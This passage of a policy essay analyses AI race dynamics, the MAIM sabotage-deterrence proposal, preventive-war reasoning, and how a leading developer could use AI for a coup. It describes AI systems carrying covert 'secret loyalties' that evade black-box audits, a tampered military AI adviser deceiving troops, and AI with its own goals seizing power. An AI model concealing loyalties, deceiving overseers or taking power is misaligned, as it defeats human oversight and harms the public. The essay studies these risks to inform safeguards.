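According to the formula, a runaway lead should make the race safer. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the follower gains nothing by competing, and the leader can take every precaution without putting itself at a disadvantage. This formalizes the argument that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful.

The model assumes that enmity stays the same as the lead grows. But enmity may grow too, because losing to a rival that is slightly ahead may mean losing some sales, while losing to one with overwhelming power may mean losing the ability to resist it. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5. By the same reasoning, a leader could make the race safer without giving up any of its lead by making defeat less bad for its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021)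 uses the model to study one way of doing this, a commitment by the winner to share its gains.

The model also fixes every team's capability at the start, so a follower that is far behind can only accept its position. A follower that expects the gap to widen, however, has its best chance now. A lead is therefore probably most provocative while it is small but growing fast, and calming only once it is so large that competing is hopeless. Even then, the follower may try something else, such as sabotage or war.

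Experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a race is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Every unsafe move increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

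The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses: players took about as many risks at a maximum of 90 per cent as at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to move unsafely just after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead, which fits the idea that being ahead makes players more cautious and being behind makes them take more risks. However, the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it applied when both players had just moved safely. Among players who had just taken a risk, being further ahead seemed to make another risk slightly more likely, if anything. A company that got ahead by hurrying may therefore not slow down, although companies and governments may behave differently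 from people playing a short game.

### Whether expecting a race creates one

The case for racing is often presented as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, the two choices are not independent, and a country that races because it expects a race may cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy, giving each side less reason to believe that the other was holding back.

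The events of *AI 2027* are consistent with this criticism. China wants a treaty in August 2027 and in November offers major concessions for a pause, and the United States turns it down both times. A reader could still take the story as a reason to race harder, and *AI 2027* has been read by millions of people, including Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Its authors wrote that they were making a prediction, not a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Verification would answer the strongest objection to one-sided restraint, which is that a rival might use the time to catch up in secret.

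## How rivals might sabotage the leader: the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

A state that is losing the AI race can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating them through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

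### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues think fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, is the event most likely to provoke an attack. They estimate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Rivals would be threatened whether or not the leader kept control of its systems. The leader might use systems it controlled to develop weapons that nobody could counter, such as missile defences good enough to cancel out a nuclear deterrent, while systems it lost control of might endanger every country.

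Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also think the decisive advantage would be the ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than any particular weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that a rival might climb. It starts with espionage to find out how far the leader has got. Next comes covert sabotage that degrades the leader's training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the data centres. Above that are threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state can stop at any rung, and the lower ones also serve as warnings that it is prepared to go higher.

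They expect this to deter a bid for dominance because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government has less reason to start a project if it expects rivals to wreck it before it succeeds. MAIM works through prevention rather than retaliation after an attack, as in mutual assured destruction, so the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

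Hendrycks and colleagues believe states already have these incentives, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. To make the resulting standoff less dangerous, they recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and developing inspections that can distinguish a threatening project from an ordinary commercial service. Finally, they advise governments not to protect their projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic step.

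### Why a declining state may prefer to fight now

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of the answer, which Robert Powell developed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that a rising state can't make binding promises about what it will do once it is stronger. It would promise to keep sharing what it has if that would prevent a war today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise later, and the declining state knows this.

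A simplified version has two states that divide some benefits every year. The declining state prefers to fight now if:

**p − c > s + (1 − s) × (q − c)**

- p is its chance of winning a war today.
- q is its chance of winning a year from now, after power has shifted.
- c is the cost of war to it, as a fraction of everything at stake.
- s is the fraction of everything at stake that falls within the coming year.

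The left side is what it can expect from a war whose winner takes everything from then on. The right side is the best peaceful outcome it can count on, which is all of the benefits this year and afterwards only as much as it could get by fighting from its weaker position.

Suppose the declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting, whether or not it wins, and the coming year is worth a twentieth of the stake. If the stake is worth 1, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

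Suppose power shifts slowly, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by two percentage points a year until it reaches 20 per cent. Then q is 0.48, and peace can be worth up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.411 to the declining state, which is enough for it to wait. The rising state can keep the peace by giving it about 78 per cent of this year's benefits and a slightly smaller share each year after that.

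If the same shift happens in a single year, q is 0.2 and peace is worth at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 to the declining state, so it fights. To prevent war, the rising state would have to hand over more than six times this year's benefits immediately, which is impossible, or promise them for later, which nobody would believe.

With these numbers, the declining state begins to prefer war when it expects to lose a little over three points in a year. The danger therefore comes from how fast a lead turns into usable power, and a much larger shift can be peaceful if it is slow enough. Pruet and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting preemption only after an abrupt jump in capability. So a large gap in AI research might not provoke anyone while factories, sensors and field trials delay the military results.

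Fearon doubts that AI will cause such a shift between nuclear powers, arguing in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr expects the shift to be slow. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come through many small steps and reach different fields at different times, and that many of its advantages will take years to become tangible. If either is right, the declining state is in the slow case and should wait. But the state acts on its estimate of q, which could be too high or too low.

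### What a rival can see

A state can deter automated research only if it can tell when its rival has begun. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things for spies to count but poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data might matter more. DeepSeek's cheaply built R1 model surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, and apparently the intelligence agencies too.

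The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold worries more about a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. Spying might not calm either side, since it is hard to tell an agent who is monitoring progress from one who is stealing it. A leader that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress, so rivals can't trust its denials even when they are true.

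Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come from developing superintelligence at all, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. A frightened state could misjudge its rival even without such a doctrine, but a state that has prepared its attacks in advance can act faster on bad intelligence, and its rival has to plan for that.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how much time rivals would have to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone outside could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. But months may not be long enough. In the fast case of Eth and Davidson's model, the whole acceleration takes about 81 days. In that time, a rival would need to notice the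 start, interpret it correctly, agree on a response and carry it out.

Another objection, from Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, is that no obvious threshold separates dangerous progress from ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. They add that red lines can be useful without being precise. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

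The comparison with the grid is imperfect because everyone would know if an attack had blacked out the United States, whereas AI research is being automated gradually and inside private companies. A company whose systems do 90 per cent of the work this month and 95 per cent the next may not know when it crossed the line. A vague threat can deter someone from an act they would recognise as forbidden, but it is less useful against a process with no obvious point at which to stop.

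Inspections would help with both problems but may create another. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), mutual verification of research slows the race during development but adds instability at the end, when one side is about to break out. This fits the logic of preventive war, because proof that a breakout has begun also shows the other side that it is running out of time to act.

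### What sabotage could achieve

The RAND critics think MAIM would fail even with good intelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its most advanced AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop, especially since it might succeed if it continues. Mazarr adds that the winner of the race could then use superintelligence to block the attack that was supposed to prevent it.

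This objection is strongest if the threat covers all advanced AI. If it covers only automated research, a state that complies can keep using its data centres for everything else, while a state that defies the threat could lose those other uses too. A narrower red line therefore gives states more to lose by crossing it, but it is also harder to monitor, because the same chips can run customer services one day and automated researchers the next.

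*Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI down without stopping it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and hope only to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. They think small attacks and explicit warnings would do some good even against a state determined to reach superintelligence. It would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was.

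The preventive war formula doesn't fit this kind of sabotage, because it assumes that the winner of a war keeps everything. A small extension gives a rough value for delay. Suppose the follower gets 40 per cent of the benefits each year until the balance of power shifts and 10 per cent afterwards, and that the coming year is again worth a twentieth of what remains. Delaying the shift by one year makes the follower's future worth about 12 per cent more. If nuclear war would leave it with nothing, the follower should sabotage the leader only if it thinks the chance of causing such a war is below 11 per cent.

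If the follower expects to get nothing after the shift, a year's delay nearly doubles the value of its future, and it should accept a risk of up to 49 per cent. This result depends on treating domination by a rival as no better than nuclear war. A government that would rather be dominated than destroyed should take a much smaller risk. Still, the follower's willingness to gamble depends mainly on how badly it expects the leader to treat it. As in Armstrong's racing model, the leader could make itself safer by making defeat less bad for the follower.

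Few of the critics expect sabotage to stay low-risk. Mazarr argues that without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, so threatening the most severe attacks is either a bluff or a path to catastrophe. Mazarr and the two RAND colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with something close to paranoia. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war because another one is doing research that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if its rival's AI were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion. It adds that a crisis over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made,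 could more easily turn into a war if both sides were racing.

RAND's strategists would rather make an attack pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it. On this view, the Cold War never became a nuclear war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a policy. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

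Hendrycks and Khoja think that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause the panic that RAND wants to avoid. *Against racing to AGI* raises the related concern that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, the only threat left would be missiles. Which side is right depends on what the follower expects to happen if it does nothing. Protecting the leader's data centres makes an attack less tempting if the follower expects a loss it can live with, but if it expects to be conquered, the protection removes its less drastic options and leaves only the more drastic ones.

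Protection would also not shorten the lead, and might lengthen it. Mazarr answers that both countries can reassure each other by promising restraint, but concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That monopoly is the closest precedent for one state alone having a weapon that might be decisive, and it ended without a preventive war.

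Some Americans considered a preventive attack. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unallied country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government tried diplomacy instead. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. The plan posed the same kind of commitment problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections at once in return for an American promise to disarm later.

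War was unattractive partly because the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. The Harmon Report, a military study of May 1949, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe. American leaders also had moral and political objections. President Truman said in 1950 that the United States did not believe in preventive war, and NSC-68, a major strategy paper written that spring, also rejected it.

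American officials also thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949, a CIA report gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The bomb closely followed an American design that spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed to Moscow.

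This is consistent with the preventive war model. The United States was the declining side, since it expected to lose its monopoly, but the decline looked slow and a war looked costly and unlikely to settle anything. The history gives less support to MAIM, in which the follower is expected to attack the leader. The Soviet Union never attacked the American programme. It stole from that programme, built its own, and relied on its army in Europe to make the monopoly hard to use. It even blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the United States had the bomb.

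The end of the US nuclear lead brought an arms race rather than safety. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis becoming a nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

The American lead in atomic weapons differed from a lead in automated AI research because atomic bombs did not design better atomic bombs. The lead didn't speed up its own growth, so the Soviet Union had good reason to think that it could wait and still catch up. A follower facing automated AI research may think that waiting makes its position hopeless. It also has many more ways to attack than the Soviet Union did, since Soviet agents could copy documents at Los Alamos but could not have shut the laboratory down from Moscow.

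Other differences make an attack on an AI project less likely. The United States could have bombed the Soviet Union in 1946 without risking nuclear retaliation, whereas the United States and China both have nuclear weapons today. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, while the military power of a superintelligence is still a forecast. A nuclear test also leaves physical evidence that other countries can collect, yet the United States still needed 25 days to detect, confirm and announce the Soviet test. A government probably could not become as certain about a rival's unreleased software that quickly.

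### How states have reacted so far

Governments don't yet seem to be acting as if a decisive shift were near. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and will stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, also concludes that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

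In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The war was already under way and the attacks did not aim to stop anyone's AI research, so they are better evidence that data centres are exposed than that a lead in AI would provoke an attack.

Some strategists in the leading country now openly discuss preventive strikes. An August report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. The report, by Jacob Stokes, nevertheless lists military strikes on Chinese data centres as an option if China seemed likely to reach AGI first, possibly before it had done so. According to an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*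 (2026), Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes.

This is closer to Groves's memorandum than to MAIM as most people describe it, since the state considering an attack is the one in front. The same article quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst, who called the idea reckless and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy, but says that discussing strikes in public still poisons the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that open discussion of red lines will make each side's intentions clearer, but at least in this case, a Chinese audience took the discussion as a threat.

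What leaders believe about AI may matter more than any of these plans. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would lead a state to attack preventively. According to the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter warns that explaining to officials how much AI could change the world may therefore also give them a reason to attack. Keeping officials ignorant is hardly safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments that don't believe in powerful AI are less likely to start a preventive war, but more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

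## How a lead could be used to seize power: the AI-enabled coups study

If no rival stops the leading developer, the people who direct it might use its advantage against their own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. This could happen even if the systems work as intended, because a developer that can make AI follow people's wishes can also make it obey a single person.

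The study concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack, which is far beyond the models of 2025. It makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Some leaders might want obedient systems just for convenience, and consider a coup only once they had the means.

### Replacing the people whom rulers need

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, go on strike or warn others. Forethought argues that AI systems that obey a single person could replace these people.

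This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the study's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, who as commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to ask for obedience. Because the army doesn't make clear which comes first, the robots will obey illegal orders in some situations.

AI companies may go through this change before armies do, because they badly want to automate their research and their executives are largely free to do it. Researchers still have influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff can also use their influence to protect a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors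 brought him back within four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A threat to resign works only if the company needs the staff making it, and a company with automated research might not.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to work normally. Foreign spies or government officials might try to introduce one, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger, especially if AI has already replaced their staff. A chief executive could order the research systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Human conspirators have to recruit people who might expose them, whereas a few compromised systems could produce a whole AI workforce with the same loyalty.

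A runaway lead would make such a loyalty harder to find. The leader might be the only organisation that understood its newest systems well enough to check them, and it might have to check them using systems with the same loyalty. Detection is difficult even without such a lead. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside tests mostly missed loyalties hidden in small open models, while checks of the training data did better.

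### Exclusive access

The study's other main concern is that only a few people might be able to use the strongest systems. Forethought calculates that the systems one project could run in 2030 might do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people, if they were as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the low figure is a quarter of that workforce and the high one is 2,500 times its size. The low figure would give a company a big commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how the company could use it to defeat a major government. The argument that a company could carry out a coup alone depends on a number much closer to the high figure.

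A lead could also turn into economic power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when both sides are on the same path. In the simplest model of such growth, an economy's size is inversely proportional to the time left before it would become infinite. If the leader has that much time left, then:

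**Leader's size ÷ follower's size = 1 + calendar lead ÷ time left**

In the model, a leader six months ahead is 5 per cent larger than its rival ten years before the leader's size would become infinite, 50 per cent larger one year before, and seven times as large one month before. Under exponential growth, the ratio would never change. No real economy becomes infinite, so the model applies only until some limit slows the leader down, and factories would probably reach such a limit long before software did.

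Cotra (2026) makes a similar argument about defence in *Could a company overpower nations?*, which notes that society increasingly needs AI to protect it from AI, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. This works while several companies have similar systems. If one company's AI became vastly better than everyone else's, the only adequate defence against it might be that same company's AI.

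### Power that grows unseen

Internal deployment can hide a company's growing power from its own government as well as from foreign rivals. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warns in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that internal deployment appears to be ungoverned. The paper describes a "winner takes all" dynamic in which a company uses its best models to build better ones and accumulates power without outsiders detecting it.

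Such a company would not have to break any law or deceive anyone, and it might have a good safety reason to keep its best model to itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies worried about releasing their strongest models. If the staff are right, withholding those models protects the public from misuse and accidents but also gives a few people exclusive access to the models.

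A company cannot keep a large data centre entirely secret, because someone has to supply its electricity and chips. But neither a foreign spy nor its own government could learn much about the company's progress by counting the chips.

### Company leaders, heads of state and factions

A company's leaders would have the best access to the technology but no lawful command over soldiers or police. They would have to take control of a force through systems they had sold to the state or by hacking, or build one of their own. A head of state already commands the armed forces and can claim a legal right to their obedience, but would still need to obtain the AI. A partnership between the two would be especially dangerous because it would combine the company's AI with the head of state's command of the armed forces.

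A faction inside a company or government has less authority than the organisation's leader, but it may have special access. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers with clearance to use the best cyber tools tamper with the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because potential opponents think they have already lost. Ordinary security protects an organisation quite well against a faction because the leader wants it to work, but protecting the organisation against its leader is harder.

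*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, puts rough probabilities on these routes. It gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8 per cent in total, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government.

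These figures come from intuition and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, so the ranking deserves more weight than the numbers. If the ranking is right, a developer trying to prevent misuse of its lead would have to worry about its most powerful customer as well as its own executives. A country that won an international race might also lose its constitutional government in the process. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts the political and military authorities above them.

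### One path and the checks along it

The table follows one of Forethought's paths in general terms, from automated research to a seizure of power by a company's executives.

| Step | Check that would have to fail |
|---|---|
| The company automates its research, and a few executives direct the AI workforce | Staff and directors insist that people from several teams keep control of important decisions |
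| The executives make the research systems answer only to them | Written rules say whom the systems obey, and other people can read and enforce them |
| The systems give the next model a secret loyalty | Separate teams review the work and the records of what the systems did |
| The model passes its safety tests | Independent auditors examine the training data and the model itself |
| The government and armed forces come to depend on the model | They buy from several suppliers whose systems can monitor each other |
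| The executives use the model to take control | Soldiers, officials and judges can still refuse, and somebody can switch the systems off |

The number of steps is reassuring only if the checks fail independently. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, all six would fail less than 2 per cent of the time. But a runaway lead could weaken all of them at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs its staff and no auditor can keep up, and that each check then has a 90 per cent chance of failing. That case alone adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk that all six fail.

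The executives would also be taking a large risk. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI completely, because they would have removed the people who could control it. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take power instead of handing it over. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but it also makes an attempt by reckless ones more dangerous to everyone else.

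### Whether existing institutions could stop it

Unlike companies, states have armies. In *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026), Emanuele Rossi observes that states keep control over regulation and military force but depend on technology they often neither develop nor own. A government could send police into a company's data centre today. It could still do so in a few years if it knew it had a reason to and its police and army could operate without the company's systems.

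Forethought imagines one company overcoming this obstacle by building a huge number of factories and robots, then using them to make weapons when the government tries to break the company up. This seems the least convincing of Forethought's paths to seizing power in the near term. Factories take time to build and are easy to see, and the government in the scenario doesn't act until the company has trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. Hacking military robots would require much less construction, but armies would first have to deploy them widely.

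Developers also depend on other companies. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A cloud company could cut off a developer that rents its computers. A chip supplier has less control, because refusing to sell new chips doesn't affect those already running. Google, a leading developer, owns its data centres, so it is its own supplier.

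Formal powers inside companies may not work under pressure, as OpenAI's board discovered. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Nobody knows whether the founders or the trust would prevail in a serious conflict over the company's mission. Outside supervision is also weak. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises a commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

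Courts and legislatures do have that sort of power, but they are slow. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work against AI workforces that move much faster. If a company had a fivefold speed-up and a court took a year to hear a case about it, the court would be judging systems five years of ordinary progress out of date.

### What makes a concentration of power illegitimate

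A developer could dominate its market without staging a coup. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's GDP. A developer could earn many times what any company does today and still pay taxes, obey judges and lose customers to a better product. People might reasonably object to its owners' extraordinary wealth, but the owners would still be subject to the law.

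Concentration also doesn't automatically lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. It adds that spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe, because it may then be hard to monitor.

Power can be legal and still be illegitimate. An executive who gives a model a secret loyalty might not be breaking any existing law. An elected president might lawfully replace thousands of officials with AI systems that never question an order, removing people who would have refused an unlawful one. A better test than legality is whether the holders gained their power through a process that others had accepted, and whether the people subject to it can still find out what the holders are doing, challenge it and take the power away. A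 coup fails both parts of this test, while the president passes the first but may be failing the second.

Popular support doesn't make a concentration of power legitimate either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what information everyone sees. These voters can't meaningfully agree to decisions they don't know about.

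The test fits less well when nobody seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. As machines replace human workers and decision-makers, that need disappears, and people could lose their influence through many separate decisions that each seem sensible. The result might be as bad as a coup, but rules against usurpers would not prevent it because there would be no usurper.

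Cotra takes a stricter view of companies than the two-part test requires, writing that they "should not have the power of nation states", however they use it. A developer that could overpower its government but chose not to would fall short of this standard. The stricter view makes sense as a precaution, because if a company's restraint is the only thing protecting the public, nobody will be able to take the power away once the company abandons that restraint. On this view, a lead becomes illegitimate when others can no longer check it, which could be long before anyone misuses it.

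### Testing the proposed protections

Forethought recommends that developers write down whom their systems obey and train them to follow the law, refuse to help with coups and refuse to insert secret loyalties. Cotra also wants developers to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and wants an outside body to verify this. A rule to obey the law would stop plainly illegal orders, but someone has to interpret it in unclear cases. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, those people have too much power. If they always defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If they rely on their own reading of the text, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought finds no clean solution and recommends testing the rules on an enormous number of difficult cases in advance.

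Refusals also get in the way of legitimate research. Lamerton and Roger had to create models with hidden loyalties to study how to detect them, and a research system that refused all such requests would not have helped. As a compromise, Forethought suggests allowing such work but recording it for later review, or requiring several people to approve it. Both options need reviewers who don't depend on the person under review.

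Forethought says audits for secret loyalties should cover the training data, the code and the model's internal workings, and that outsiders should ideally carry them out. This agrees with what Lamerton and Roger found. But at a fivefold speed-up, a company would make 15 months of ordinary progress during a three-month audit. Unless the company waits for the result, the auditors will be approving a model it has already replaced. An audit requirement therefore works properly only if it also limits how fast the company moves from one model generation to the next.

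Sharing access is the protection that bears most directly on a lead. Forethought would share different abilities with different people:

- Skill at strategy and persuasion should usually go to the public, because it is mostly useful and is dangerous mainly when one side has it alone.
- Cyber skills should go first to those who defend critical systems.
- AI research ability should go to employees from several teams and to auditors.
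- Military research should stay restricted, but several branches of government should supervise it.

Cotra proposes a simpler rule, that a company must sell any model it uses internally. This would prevent exclusive access and make it easier for rivals to imitate the leader. But it would be a poor rule for a model that can design weapons, and if the staff worries that Mills reported are justified, it might force a company to choose between selling a dangerous system and giving up its use. That could be an advantage, since a company that thought a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it to build the next one. Even with access to the same model, though, a customer who can afford to run a thousand copies would have much less power than a developer running a hundred million.

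Another response is to put the leading project under government control. Forethought accepts that a single national project might reduce racing and improve security. But such a project would have no comparable rival to check its systems, and it would give a head of state the exclusive access that a company's leaders would otherwise have. A reader of Cotra's article thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would bring its own concentration of power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that features that enable authoritarianism, such as centralised mass data and gaps in oversight, appear in all of them, including democracies, and don't need advanced AI. If governments do create a central project, Forethought wants legislators, courts and preferably allied countries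 to oversee it.

All of these measures have to constrain senior leaders, who usually have the authority to remove them. Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives, for example by dividing development among separate teams and keeping a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone can tell if the model has changed. Anthropic's framework also considers insiders up to the chief executive. A determined leader might still dismantle such controls, but would have to do it in front of people who could object, and Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance.

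Forethought also hopes that powerful people will support these limits because none of them knows who will end up in a position to seize power, and each would rather be safe from the others. This is a good reason to agree on limits while several developers are closely matched. It weakens as one of them pulls ahead, because the leader then has less to fear from the others and more to lose from the rules.

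## Anthropic's research automation threshold and the safeguards attached to it

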